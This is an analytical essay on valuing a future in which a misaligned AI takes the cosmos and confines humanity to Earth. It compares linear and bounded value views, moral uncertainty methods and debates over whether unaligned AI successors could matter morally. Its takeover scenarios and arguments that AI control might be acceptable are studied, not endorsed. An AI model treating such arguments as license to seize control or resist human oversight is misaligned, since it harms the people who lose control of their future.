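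Forethought suggests that getting close to the maximum would take trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience. If *K* is 10²⁴ and each life counts as one unit, 10¹⁷ biological people reach only 10⁻⁷ of the maximum, while the middle digital case reaches 0.44. Forethought prefers to count experiences rather than lives, which raises the estimate for Earth. If each life lasts a century, or about three billion seconds, 10¹⁷ lives contain about 3 × 10²⁶ one-second experiences. That would be more than enough to come close to the maximum if the experiences differed enough from one another.

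In replies to readers of *The Saturation View*, MacAskill says that even a joyful and highly diverse future might achieve only a small fraction of possible value if all its lives were human or inspired by humans. So whether the AI lets people create very different kinds of minds could matter more than how much energy it leaves them. The AI's own civilization might also contain some of those kinds of minds.

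On this view, aliens reduce the value of human lives only if their experiences resemble ours. But one reader objects that an infinite, varied universe would already contain every possible experience infinitely many times, so nothing humanity did could add value. Forethought prefers to answer this with hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers to include infinitely small ones, so that another happy life still adds an infinitely small amount of value. With the curve *x*/(*x* + 1), though, those gains are proportional to the number of lives, which gives the same answer for Earth as the linear view.

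Other people may care more about what a civilization discovers than about how varied its experiences are. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that each tenfold increase in the number of people who have ever lived adds the same amount of valuable knowledge. Going from the 10¹¹ people who have lived so far to 10⁵² takes 41 such steps. Biological people on Earth would complete six, for an *f* of about 0.15, and the middle digital case would complete nearly 13, for about 0.31. Value has no upper limit under this rule, and Forethought sets such views aside because they share most of the problems of both bounded and linear ones. If only a limited amount is worth knowing, a civilization confined to Earth might learn most of it.

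If humans were confined to Earth, the AI would probably make discoveries before they did. People could still have most of the value of knowledge if that value comes from understanding things, but they would have little of it if it comes from being first.

### Totalling goods and bads

The curves so far cover only good things, but a real civilization would also contain some suffering. A bounded view can handle this in two ways. Joint totalling subtracts the bads, *b*, from the goods, *g*, and applies the curve to the result, so value is *V*(*g* − *b*). Separate totalling applies a curve to each and then subtracts, which gives *V*(*g*) − *V*(*b*) if goods and bads have the same curve.

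The first two rows of the table use the exponential curve with *B* at 1 and a society with one unit of bads for every ten units of goods. The first row shows this society confined to Earth, and the second shows it spread across the cosmos.

| | Separate totalling | Joint totalling |
|---|---|---|
| Earth: 1 unit of goods, 0.1 of bads | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Cosmos: 10³² units of goods, 10³¹ of bads | 0 | 1 |

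A society confined to Earth has about the same value whether its goods and bads are totalled jointly or separately. If the society expands across the cosmos, its value reaches the upper limit under joint totalling, but under separate totalling it is no better than extinction, because its goods and bads have both reached their limits. Under separate totalling, confining humanity to Earth could therefore be better than letting it settle the cosmos, unless the settlers eliminated nearly all suffering.

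Forethought shows that if a utopia around one star achieves at least half of the maximum value and a civilization fills 10²² stars, one part in 10²² of bad uses is enough to keep the total below half of that maximum. The same share of the world's roughly $400 trillion of wealth would be a few millionths of a cent. For the same reason, a single star system of suffering in the AI's territory could cancel most of the good on Earth.

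Joint totalling avoids this sensitivity but has an odd feature that Forethought calls scale-tipping. Suppose that many millions of galaxies of happiness exactly balance a million galaxies of misery, so the future is worth 0, the same as extinction. Adding a common-sense utopia around one more star would then raise the future's value above 0.5. It is hard to believe that one star system could matter so much next to a million galaxies of misery.

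Either method also requires a view on whether badness levels off. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes an "infernotopia" that uses the whole solar system to support beings in excruciating pain. One ten times as large seems roughly ten times as bad, which suggests that badness does not level off. If so, and if a solar-system utopia is already nearly as good as any future can be, the worst use of the 10²² reachable star systems would be at least 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Even a one-in-10²² chance of that outcome would make humanity's survival bad in expectation. Confining people to Earth would stop them from causing such a future, but the AI could still cause it.

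Setting a limit on how bad a world can be removes this problem but creates another. Suppose there is an even chance that the universe is empty or that it already contains an enormous amount of suffering. An action would add one barely good life in the first case and a trillion lives of suffering in the second. Under such a limit, the extra suffering can count for so little that the action ranks as better than doing nothing. Forethought considers the treatment of very bad worlds the strongest argument against its Saturation View.

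## Weighing the views under moral uncertainty

Someone who is sure that value is linear in resources should put the surviving share under confinement near 10⁻³², while someone who is sure that value levels off after roughly an Earth's worth of good lives should put it near 0.8. Both views have serious problems, so many people will be sure of neither, and the two estimates are too far apart to pick a number between them by intuition.

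A test case helps compare ways of combining the views. Suppose humanity can either accept comfortable, permanent confinement or take a gamble with a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. Anyone whose *f* is below 0.1 should consider the gamble better. The gamble is 10³¹ times as good as confinement on the linear view, while confinement is eight times as good as the gamble on the bounded view.

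### Averaging the verdicts

One policy is to act on whichever moral theory seems most likely. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, call this My Favorite Theory and reject it. One problem is that the result depends on how finely one divides theories. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, describe someone with 90% credence (degree of confidence) in utilitarianism, spread evenly over ten variants, and 10% in egoism. Each variant gets only 9%, so this person would act on egoism. The same problem arises with bounded views because they come with many different ceilings. A person with 40% credence in the linear view and 60% in bounded views would put *f* at 0.8 if she counted the bounded views as one theory, but at 10⁻³² if she counted them as three equally likely theories.

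*Moral Uncertainty* defends a different policy, maximizing expected choiceworthiness. Choiceworthiness is a number for how strongly a theory supports an option. To find an option's expected choiceworthiness, one multiplies each theory's number by one's credence in that theory and adds up the results, just as one would average over uncertain facts. This policy explains why hedging can be reasonable. In one of the book's examples, Rebecca is evenly split between thinking that a good life consists of pleasure and thinking it consists of self-realization. She can have a great deal of either with almost none of the other, or nearly the maximum of both. Neither theory ranks the mixed life first, but it has the highest average and is plainly the sensible choice.

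Averaging across moral views requires a common unit of value. *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (Greaves and Ord, 2017) compares 4 people with an average wellbeing of 50 to 16 people with an average of 25. The total view prefers the larger group by 200, since its total is 400 against 200, while the average view prefers the smaller group by 25. With equal credence in each view, the larger group seems to win. But multiplying the average view's scores by a million would make the smaller group win, without changing anything the average view implies on its own.

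In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill apply this kind of averaging to common-sense utopia. They give equal credence to three views, each of which values the best feasible future at 1 and extinction at 0. As before, 0.0001 represents a very small number and −10,000 a very large negative one.

| View | Common-sense utopia | Worst feasible future |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.0001 | −1 |
| Bounded above and below | 0.8 | −1 |
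| Bounded above only | 0.8 | −10,000 |

The utopia's average score is (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.533. Confinement on good terms also scores about 0.8 on the bounded curve used earlier and practically nothing on the linear view, so it gets nearly the same average. Someone who went only by these averages would refuse the test gamble.

This average assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views. Moorhouse and MacAskill call that choice "entirely arbitrary", and the answer depends almost completely on it.

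### Raising the stakes of the linear view

Let *c* be a person's credence in the linear view, with the rest of her credence in bounded views. Let *S* be the size of the gap between extinction and the best future on the linear view, divided by the size of the same gap on the bounded views. If *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the surviving shares on the linear and bounded views, her overall surviving share is

*f* = [*c*·*S*·*f*₁ + (1 − *c*)·*f*₂] / [*c*·*S* + (1 − *c*)]

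The denominator keeps the value of the best feasible future at 1. With *c* at one third, *S* at 1 and *f*₂ at 0.8, the formula gives 0.533 again.

*S* might be enormous. Suppose the linear and bounded views agree on how much good a utopia around one star contains. That is already most of the possible good on the bounded view, but the best future on the linear view contains about 10²² times as much, because there are about 10²² star systems to fill. *S* is then roughly 10²², and *f* falls from 0.533 to 1.6 × 10⁻²².

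| Credence in the linear view | *f* if *S* = 1 | *f* if *S* = 100 | *f* if *S* = 1 million | *f* if *S* = 10²² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.79 | 0.40 | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 8 × 10⁻²¹ |
| 10% | 0.72 | 0.07 | 7 × 10⁻⁶ | 7 × 10⁻²² |
| One third | 0.53 | 0.02 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻²² |
| 90% | 0.08 | 0.0009 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ | 9 × 10⁻²⁴ |

Credence affects *f* much less than *S* does. Moving from 1% to 90% credence in the linear view lowers *f* by a factor of ten when *S* is 1 and by a factor of about a thousand when *S* is 10²². Raising *S* from 1 to 10²² lowers *f* by 20 to 22 orders of magnitude, depending on the credence. The value of *f* falls to half the bounded view's 0.8 when *S* equals (1 − *c*)/*c*, which is 99 for someone with 1% credence in the linear view. To keep *f* near 0.8 when *S* is 10²², a person would need a credence in the linear view well below one in 10²², which nobody could justify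 on a contested moral question.

Even so, moral uncertainty doesn't reduce *f* all the way to the linear answer of 10⁻³². With *S* at 10²², *f* is ten billion times as large as that, and almost all of it comes from the bounded view.

### Ways to fix the common unit

Several methods pick two outcomes and assume that all the views agree on the difference in value between them. If the outcomes are extinction and the best future, *S* equals 1. If they are the worst and best futures, which is called range normalization, *S* stays at 1 for the view bounded on both sides. But range normalization gives hardly any weight to the good futures of the view bounded only above, because most of that view's range lies below zero. With the scores in the first table, confinement is worth about 0.40 under range normalization, and about the same if the two outcomes are the worst future and extinction. A person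 using any of these methods would refuse the test gamble.

Moorhouse and MacAskill object that these methods depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the affectable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. On a linear view, funding a hospital still did the same amount of good, but that good's share of the best feasible future's value fell by a factor of over a billion. If the best future always counts as 1, the linear view's influence on whether to fund the hospital shrinks by the same factor, which Moorhouse and MacAskill find absurd.

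The objection is persuasive, but the discovery has a large effect under any method. If the hospital keeps its weight, *S* grows a billionfold instead, and someone who thought in 1910 that confinement preserved a good part of humanity's potential may have to conclude by 1930 that it preserves almost none. This result is easier to accept because, on the linear view, the astronomers had found a billion times as much to lose.

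Variance normalization rescales the views so that their scores have the same variance under a prior probability distribution over outcomes. Suppose, for simplicity, that the future has a 50% chance of being a small utopia worth 0.8 on the bounded view, a one-in-10,000 chance of being the best feasible future, and otherwise ends in extinction. The bounded view's scores have a standard deviation of about 0.4. The linear view's scores are zero except in the rare best case, so their standard deviation is only 0.01. Rescaling makes *S* about 40, which with one third credence in the linear view gives an *f* of 0.04, low enough to take the gamble. If the best future instead had a 10% chance and extinction 40%, *S* would be about 1.4 and *f* about 0.47, so the person would refuse.

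Another method, which *Beyond Existential Risk* lists as "standard value", gives one small, familiar difference, such as whether someone stubbed a toe today, the same value on both views. If the good in the world so far is well below the bounded view's ceiling, the first Earth's worth of happy lives will also have roughly the same value on both. Value keeps growing through 10³² Earths on the linear view but levels off after about one on the bounded view, so *S* is about 10³² and *f* is about 2 × 10⁻³².

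This method is awkward for anyone who uses it to support the linear view, because it can give even more weight to views with higher stakes. Suppose another view agreed with the linear one about the value of a single happy Earth, but held that value grows with the square of resources. On that view the cosmos would be worth 10⁶⁴ Earths, and a credence in it of more than about 10⁻³² would be enough to override the linear view. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a similar escalation among views on which the very best use of resources is a thousand, a hundred thousand, or ten billion times as good as most other uses. Unless credence falls as fast as the stakes rise, the expected value of the best use grows without limit.

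Moorhouse and MacAskill also suggest comparing the views in pairs. The linear view and the view bounded only above plausibly agree about suffering, since both treat twice as much suffering as twice as bad. Lowering the ceiling on good things moves the second view toward strict negative utilitarianism, on which only preventing bads matters, and which also seems to agree with ordinary utilitarianism about how bad they are. The two bounded views plausibly agree about everything between zero and the ceiling, since any reason for a particular ceiling applies to both. Linking these comparisons makes *S* 10,000 with the first table's scores, and about 10²² if a utopia around one star nearly reaches the ceiling.

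This table collects the results for a person with one third credence in the linear view.

| What the views agree on | *f* for confinement | 10% gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between extinction and the best future | 0.53 | Refuse |
| Gap between the worst and best futures | 0.40 | Refuse |
| Variance, if the best future has a 10% chance | 0.47 | Refuse |
| Variance, if it has a 0.01% chance | 0.04 | Take |
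| Pairwise comparison | 2 × 10⁻²² | Take |
| A stubbed toe | 2 × 10⁻³² | Take |

The method matters just as much when very bad futures are possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a cautious option with an ambitious one. The cautious option has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious option has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. If the views are scaled so that the gap between extinction and the best future is the same on each, the cautious option scores 0.53 and the ambitious one about −333, because the dystopia is so bad on the view bounded only above. With pairwise comparison, the cautious option scores 0.05 and the ambitious one 0.5. When the views are compared by variance, the cautious option scores slightly higher.

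Moorhouse and MacAskill tentatively conclude that *S* is above 1 on the most plausible methods, so when every option is better than extinction, linear views should get more weight than one's credence in them. *Beyond Existential Risk* adds that none of the methods it lists makes the best future worth more on a reasonable bounded view than on an unbounded one. So 0.53 is close to the highest value this kind of averaging can give someone with one-third credence in the linear view.

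### How the total view comes to dominate

Greaves and Ord reach a similar result for a wider set of theories. They consider someone who divides her credence among the total view, the average view, variable-value views and person-affecting views, which count only people who already exist or who will exist whatever one does. They show that in certain choices involving large enough populations, the option the total view recommends has the highest expected value. This holds however low her credence in the total view is, provided it isn't zero and the common unit doesn't change with population size.

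The gain on the total view can come to exceed the loss on rival views in two ways. First, suppose we add one happy person whose wellbeing is below the average. The average view counts this as a loss, but the loss shrinks toward zero as the existing population grows, while the gain on the total view stays the same. Second, rival views may count the sacrifice people alive today make for space settlement as a loss, but that loss has a limit, while the gain on the total view grows with every new settlement.

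Their example of space settlement uses modest numbers. Humanity settles 100,000 planets, about one in a million of those in the Milky Way. Each settlement lasts 200,000 years with a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life. To make this possible, people on Earth accept a 10% lower quality of life for a century. If the total view and a person-affecting view agree about the value of benefits to existing people, the total view favors settlement 100 million times as strongly as the person-affecting view opposes it. A person should therefore support settlement if her credence in the total view exceeds about one in 100 million.

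The same unit also works for the test gamble, in which existing people have much more to lose. If eight billion people have an average of 40 years left, a 90% chance of extinction takes about 3 × 10¹¹ years of life from them in expectation. Bostrom's lower bound for the reachable universe is 10³⁴ years of biological human life, so a 10% chance of filling it is worth 10³³ years on the total view. The total view then determines the choice if credence in it is more than about 1/(3 × 10²¹) of the credence in the person-affecting view.

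Greaves and Ord add a qualification about critical-level views, on which a new life improves the world only if its wellbeing is above some threshold. These views keep their influence in large populations, and several of them combine into one. A person with 40% credence in the total view and 10% in a view with threshold α will act as if she had 50% credence in a view with threshold α/5. If her combined threshold were high and most lives in a settled cosmos would be mediocre, the number of those lives would count against settlement, and confinement to Earth would look better. But the best feasible future presumably contains much better lives.

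Greaves and Ord find that the total view may or may not dominate in practice when theories are given equal influence by a structural method, such as equalizing their variance, instead of being scaled to agree about the value of particular benefits.

### Whether to accept the result

Some readers will take this dominance as proof that the averaging method is wrong, and Greaves and Ord have some sympathy with them. A minute credence that setting cats on fire is tremendously good shouldn't lead anyone to do it. Greaves and Ord compare such cases with Pascal's Mugging, in which an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomically large reward in return. But they think population ethics is usually more like insuring a house, because the total view is one of the main contenders and an honest inquirer should probably give it at least 1% credence.

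By this reasoning, a 10% chance of the cosmos combined with 1% credence in the total view is not a mugging, because the two multiply to one in a thousand and people insure against less likely events. A one-in-10²⁰ chance of the cosmos would be a mugging even for someone certain of the total view. A rule that ignores only absurdly small probabilities would therefore not prevent *f* from collapsing in the 10% gamble.

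A more basic objection is that comparisons of value between theories are meaningless. If so, *S* is undefined, and a person who is unsure between the two views has no overall *f*. Greaves and Ord describe three replies. The first is to compare theories using cases where they agree, such as benefits to existing people. The second is to scale the theories so that they are equal in some structural feature, such as variance. The third is that each theory has its own absolute scale, so two versions of the linear view can rank all options the same way but differ on how much is at stake. The correct *S* is then also uncertain.

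When a person averages over that uncertainty, the result depends on which view's unit she holds fixed. Suppose she has one third credence in the linear view and thinks that *S* is 1 with 99% probability and 10²² with 1% probability. If she holds the bounded view's unit fixed, the linear view's average stakes are 10²⁰ and her *f* is about 2 × 10⁻²⁰. If she holds the linear view's unit fixed, the bounded view's average stakes are 0.99 and her *f* is 0.53. She has no basis in the case for choosing either unit. Greaves and Ord also mention a subjectivist position, on which each person must choose a standard of comparison but no rule determines which one. On that position, of two equally reasonable people with identical credences, one could put *f* at 0.53 and the other at 10⁻²².

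### A parliament of theories

Newberry and Ord develop an approach, first suggested by Bostrom, that avoids comparing units of value across moral theories. A person imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it, and does what the parliament would decide. The delegates bargain before they vote, believing that each option will win with a probability equal to its share of the votes. In fact the option with the most votes wins, but the false belief gives even a large majority a reason to make concessions, because the majority thinks the minority might win.

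Suppose the parliament has 67 delegates for the bounded view and 33 for the linear view. If they voted on the test case without bargaining, they would expect confinement with 67% probability and the gamble with 33%. That lottery is worth 0.57 to the bounded delegates and 0.033 to the linear ones. A more careful attempt to escape might have a 5% chance of the best future, a 10% chance of extinction and an 85% chance of continued confinement. This option is worth 0.73 to the bounded delegates and 0.05 to the linear ones, so both groups prefer it to the lottery and have reason to vote for it.

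Maximizing expected choiceworthiness would lead to the same compromise only if *S* were between about 3 and 25. It would lead to confinement if *S* were lower and to the 10% gamble if *S* were higher. Newberry and Ord regard this tendency toward extreme options as a defect of averaging.

If no compromise is available, confinement wins by 67 votes to 33. The linear delegates might still gain votes by offering to give up their say on other matters. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, an online discussion of the model, explains that such trades can let even a theory with little support prevail on the issues that are most important under that theory. But a 90% risk of extinction is also the most important issue the bounded delegates could face, so they would be very unlikely to trade away their votes on it. They might trade away their votes on a gamble that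 raised the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point in return for a better chance of the cosmos.

The parliament's majority preferences can form a cycle. With three theories and three options, two thirds of the delegates can prefer *A* to *B*, two thirds *B* to *C*, and two thirds *C* to *A*. If the parliament takes decisions one at a time, it can also miss trades between them and end up with a series of choices that is worse, according to every theory, than another available series. Taking all of life's decisions at once would avoid this, but nobody could work out the result. Newberry and Ord think some such defect is almost unavoidable for a method that avoids fanaticism, for the reason Beckstead and Thomas gave about tiny probabilities.

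### Trading influence between universes

Wei Dai (2014) argues in *Is the Potential Astronomical Waste in Our Universe Too Small to Care About?* that bargaining would leave linear views with almost no influence in a universe like ours. In his example, Tom, a total utilitarian, and Eve, an egoist, don't yet know whether their universe can support 10¹²⁰ computations or 3↑↑↑3, a number written as a tower of trillions of exponents. They think the two equally likely. They agree that Tom will give Eve everything he owns, $1 million, if the universe turns out to be small, and that Eve will give Tom $100,000 if it is large. Tom accepts this because a little extra influence over the large universe is worth far more to him than everything he could do in the small one.

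Delegates in a moral parliament could make the same deal. Those who hold linear views would trade their votes in small universes for votes in vast ones. The best current estimates put our universe at around 10¹²⁰ computations, which counts as small, so the linear delegates would have given up their votes here, and delegates who care little about the size of the future would control the parliament. Even for someone with considerable credence in the linear view, *f* would then be close to 0.8, and the parliament would refuse the test gamble. Forethought mentions a similar argument as a possible reply to its conclusion that linear views should count for more.

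Nobody actually made this deal, so Wei Dai's argument requires people to act as if they had, because they would have wanted to before they knew the size of the universe. Some decision theories support this reasoning, but one commenter on the post concedes that these theories may be wrong and that nobody has worked out what they imply for humans. Another commenter doubts that the deal is needed, because a philanthropist who learns that the universe is small should spend less on the distant future anyway, as there is less to gain there. That would lower the stakes of the linear view, but they would remain enormous with 10²² stars still in reach.

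Wei Dai admits that the conclusion made him more skeptical of the parliamentary model. But he points out that forbidding such trades also creates a problem, since a person may then choose one option when another is at least as good according to each of her theories. The trades also depend on the order of discoveries, which makes them hard to take seriously as a guide to ethics. Before the 1920s, linear delegates would have bargained for more influence if the universe proved as large as astronomers were about to find. They would have given up some of that influence later, when astronomers discovered that the accelerating expansion of space limits what anyone can reach.

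Wei Dai's *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018) accepts that a total utilitarian may reject the trade, and suggests looking for value outside our universe. If our world is a simulation in a much larger one, a superintelligence descended from humans might find a way to affect the larger world. Linear delegates would then have a reason to keep their votes in our universe, because whoever controls our cosmos would have far more resources to find a way than people confined to Earth.

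## The value of what the AI does with the rest of the cosmos

Most of the estimates so far assume that the AI does nothing good or bad with the rest of the cosmos, so its efficiency *q* is 0. On a linear view, people on Earth add at most about 10⁻³² to *f*, while the AI adds almost exactly *q*. If *q* is more than about 10⁻³² above or below zero, the AI therefore affects *f* more than people on Earth ever do.

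A tiny share of the AI's computing could be enough to reach that size. Suppose one in every 10³⁰ of its computing operations belongs to a mind as happy as any mind can be, and the rest produce nothing of value. Then *q* is 10⁻³⁰, a hundred times the value of a perfect Earth. If those operations instead belong to minds in equally intense agony, *f* is about −10⁻³⁰.

Uncertainty has a similar effect. Someone might be almost sure that what the AI makes is worthless, but allow a one-in-a-billion chance that it is a millionth as good as the best use of the same resources. Their expected *q* is then 10⁻¹⁵, which is worth 10¹⁷ Earths. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, counts misaligned AI takeover among "roughly zero-value" futures. That is fair on a scale where the best feasible future is worth 1, but it describes 10⁻¹⁵ as well as it describes 10⁻³². An *f* of 10⁻³² is right only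 for someone who is certain that *q* is 0 or thinks the chances of good and bad balance almost exactly.

### Soares's case for a worthless cosmos

Nate Soares expects a misaligned AI to make the cosmos close to worthless. In 2022 he and Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI, sorted possible futures into seven bins. The right-hand column of the table translates each bin into a value of *q*.

| Bin | How good the future is | *q* |
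|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | At least 95% of the potential value | 0.95 or more |
| Weak utopia | At least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious but merely human civilizations | Below 0.95 |
| Pretty good | At least as good as filling it with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 | Lower, but above 0 |
| Conscious meh | Worse than that but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience | 0 or somewhat above |
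| Unconscious meh | The same, with little or no conscious experience | 0 or somewhat above |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | Below 0 |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physics allows | As far below 0 as possible |

Soares expects a misaligned AI to produce "unconscious meh" by default. Training would leave the AI with some accidental goal, and the most efficient way to satisfy it might be to turn all available matter into tiny molecular structures, which he calls squiggles. He puts the probability of strong dystopia at practically zero, because it would take an agent working deliberately against everything people value.

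Soares ranks three other possible heirs to the cosmos above such an AI: humans with an aligned superintelligence, then humans who never build one, then a random alien species that solved its own alignment problem. He guesses that value drops by a large factor at each step. Aliens rank above the AI because evolution would have shaped their values somewhat as it shaped ours, whereas developers select an AI for whatever makes it capable quickly. But Soares also expects the worst outcomes, like the best, to come from conscious aliens, because a species that cares about pleasure and pain could produce vast amounts of either, while an AI that makes squiggles has no reason to produce any.

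Much of this pessimism rests on Soares's view of consciousness. He imagines a time machine that carries out a random series of actions, checks whether the universe has filled with paperclips and, if it hasn't, resets time and tries another series. The machine would seem to plan, build factories and outwit anyone who tried to stop it, although it never thinks. So in principle, steering the world toward a goal doesn't require experience. He suspects that human consciousness involves a faulty shortcut that evolution happened upon and AI developers probably won't find.

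The time machine example shows that goal-seeking without experience is possible, but gives little reason to think it is likely. Real AI systems can't reset time, so they have to model the world and their own place in it, which is closer to what brains do.

Soares is about 90% confident that if someone made hundreds of unrelated superintelligent AIs, fewer than 1% would be conscious. He thinks practically none would be, and he is less sure of this general picture than of what it implies for any particular AI. On a linear view, the 10% chance that he is wrong matters more than the 90% chance that he is right. If consciousness is common in that 10%, and the works of conscious AIs are on average a thousandth as good as the best use of resources, the expected *q* is about 0.1 × 0.001, or 10⁻⁴. Most of the cases in which the cosmos fills with suffering also fall within that 10%.

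The two "meh" bins are also very wide. A future with a *q* of 10⁻¹⁰ would surely fall in one of them, yet on a linear view it would contain as much good as 10²² perfect Earths.

### Successors worth having

In 2018, Paul Christiano asked which unaligned AIs, if any, would be good successors to humanity. He counts an AI as a good successor if handing it the universe would be better than a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If a cosmos under an aligned AI is worth *A*, a good successor has a *q* above 0.9 × *A*.

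Christiano guessed that unaligned AIs pursuing their own goals might recover about 25% of the value humanity would lose by failing at alignment. He was very unsure, and thought further work could move the figure to 0% or above 90%. If *A* is 0.1, his guess implies that *q* is 0.025, and a happy Earth adds a negligible amount to that.

Christiano distinguishes two properties of an AI that people easily confuse. It may be able to suffer or flourish, in which case people shouldn't mistreat it, and it may want things that are good to bring about. What it wants matters much more for the long-run future than its own welfare does, because its wants determine what happens to billions of galaxies. Christiano worries that compassionate people will start by defending the welfare of AIs and end up defending whatever AIs choose to do. He thinks comparing AIs to corporations is just as apt as comparing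 them to children who grow up to make strange art, as optimists like to do. He imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of profit or some remnant of that goal.

He gives an example of a good unaligned successor, though he calls the idea insane. A civilization simulates a planet until intelligent beings evolve. Shortly before these beings match the civilization's technology, it shows them the real world and gives them control of it. If every civilization did this, each would give up its home and gain another inside someone else's simulation, which seems better for everyone than a 10% risk of extinction. Selfish civilizations could exploit the scheme by accepting a new world while keeping their old one. To prevent this, the simulators would first test whether their simulated beings would make the same offer to others.

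Christiano suspects that beings produced by the same sort of process as humans would do about as well as humans, because goodness probably doesn't depend on details such as the size of their planet. Soares ranks random aliens well below humans, so he evidently thinks goodness depends on much more than Christiano supposes. The AI in the confinement scenario would fail Christiano's test, since it took nearly everything from the civilization that made it. That is evidence that it isn't generous, but a selfish civilization could still be happy.

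According to Christiano, many people feel that we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they do. One person who replied to him would not much mind even a paperclip maximizer, because human civilization would have left a permanent mark on the universe and our biological descendants in a million years may have values that seem just as ridiculous to us. But if value requires someone to experience it, a mark that nobody experiences leaves *q* at 0.

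Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, gives a more cautious reason to look beyond human interests. He thinks the cosmos probably already contains beings far more powerful than us, such as distant civilizations, the operators of a simulation we live in, or a god, and that they may share norms. People would then have moral and practical reasons to build a superintelligence that respects those norms, and insisting on human values at all costs might be arrogant. He also suggests that alignment failures everywhere might produce AIs misaligned in the same direction. If so, the AI that confined humanity might get on well with its neighbors, and the prevailing norms might partly match its own.

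### Barnett's case for parity, and the replies

Matthew Barnett argues in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024) that a total utilitarian has no clear reason to prefer a cosmos under human control to one under unaligned AIs. Total utilitarianism counts happiness equally no matter who has it, so on this view alignment matters only if it leads to a future with more happy minds, and Barnett sees no strong reason to think it does.

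An AI with an apparently pointless goal could still enjoy achieving it. Barnett sees no more moral worth in wanting a luxury watch than in wanting to make a paperclip, but a person who gets the watch feels satisfaction, and so might the AI. He also doubts that AIs' goals would be so strange, because developers train AIs largely on human data. Even AIs that don't share human preferences will probably absorb human concepts of what is valuable.

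Barnett thinks humans are not very utilitarian either. Most people spend mainly on themselves and their families. They create other conscious beings mostly for their own purposes, such as raising animals for meat, and they would rather preserve a wilderness than fill it with happy computers. Alignment might also make a small human population extremely rich, and a total utilitarian could prefer the far larger population with lower incomes that unaligned AIs would have had. Barnett still supports alignment work because it would benefit people alive today.

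If he is right, *q* is about equal to the human baseline *h*. With *h* at 0.1, confinement would be worth about 0.1 on a linear view, 10³¹ times its value if *q* were 0.

In the comments on Barnett's essay, Ryan Greenblatt replies that nearly all value will come from people or AIs who set out to create it, rather than as a by-product of economic activity. A mind designed to live well could contain far more value per unit of computing than one designed to work. Even two agents who both want to create good experiences may disagree about which are best, so one could easily get a hundred times less value from the same computers by the other's standards. Greenblatt expects humans who reflect on their values to end up with values much closer to his own than AIs would.

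Barnett answers that pleasure counts just as much when someone pursues it selfishly. Greenblatt agrees in principle, but thinks selfish owners would create too few minds. Ten billion humans who only enjoyed themselves would use the cosmos very inefficiently, and current training seems more likely to give AIs preferences about outcomes in the world than about their own experiences.

Greenblatt's position gains some support from Forethought, which expects the value of different uses of resources to have a fat-tailed distribution, with a few uses far better than nearly all the rest. An AI that wasn't looking for those uses would be unlikely to find them by chance. But this shows only that *q* is small compared with 1. Suppose the AI uses a millionth of its computing for conscious workers, who get a millionth as much wellbeing per unit of computing as the best possible minds would. Then *q* is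 10⁻¹², which is equivalent to 10²⁰ Earths.

In a toy model by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, a million different value systems are compatible with human moral concepts, and one of them is Shah's. Humanity holds a thousand of them, including his, and gives each a thousandth of the weight. An unaligned AI draws *S* systems at random from the million. The chance that it draws Shah's is *S*/1,000,000, and if it does, his values get 1/*S* of the weight. Their expected weight is therefore one millionth, whatever *S* is, so by his values the AI looks a thousand times worse than humanity.

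The gap is so wide because only one system in a million is good in the model. If instead a fraction *p* of the systems would satisfy Shah equally well, the AI's expected weight on good systems is *p*. Humanity's is 0.001 + 0.999 × *p*, because one of its thousand systems is certainly good and the others are as random as the AI's. If *p* is 1%, humanity's expected weight is about 0.011 and the AI's is 0.010, so the two are almost the same.

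Barnett seems to believe something like this. He thinks wanting to create many good experiences is a simple aim that many kinds of minds would arrive at, much as many civilizations might independently build pyramids. He also objects that Shah's reasoning would count against the next generation of humans, whose values are unknown too. Shah replies that he shares far more background with those humans than with an AI. Shah is right that, all else equal, keeping values known to be good is better than drawing new ones, but how much better depends on *p*, which neither of them can measure. Even Shah's figure of one in a million would make *q* about 10⁻⁶ if the AI used its resources in proportion to those weights, and that share would equal 10²⁶ Earths.

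Some people go further than Barnett and describe even the replacement of humanity by AI as a local, short-term disaster. They argue that it would be terrible for the eight billion people it killed, but that an AI civilization would still fill the cosmos. By that reasoning, confining humans to Earth would hardly be a disaster, because it would spare those eight billion people.

The argument works only if the two civilizations would be almost exactly equal in value. If the cosmos can hold Bostrom's 10⁵² lives, a difference of one part in 10⁴² between them is worth 10¹⁰ lives, more than the number of people now alive. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of humans keeping control for good would leave an enormous amount at stake, so it doesn't save the argument to say that humans will probably lose control sooner or later and that preventing one takeover only delays the loss.

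### What sparing humans suggests about the AI

If an AI spares humans because it cares about them slightly, it probably absorbed other human values too. If it spent even a trillionth of its resources on creating good lives, and spent them well, *q* would be 10⁻¹², and the good it did elsewhere would be worth 10²⁰ times as much as Earth. On a linear view, the AI's decision to spare humans would then matter mainly as evidence of how it was using the rest of the cosmos.

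If the AI leaves humans Earth only because it respects beings who already exist or expects a reward from simulators, that is weaker evidence that it will use the rest of the cosmos well, since neither motive suggests that it will do anything worthwhile there.

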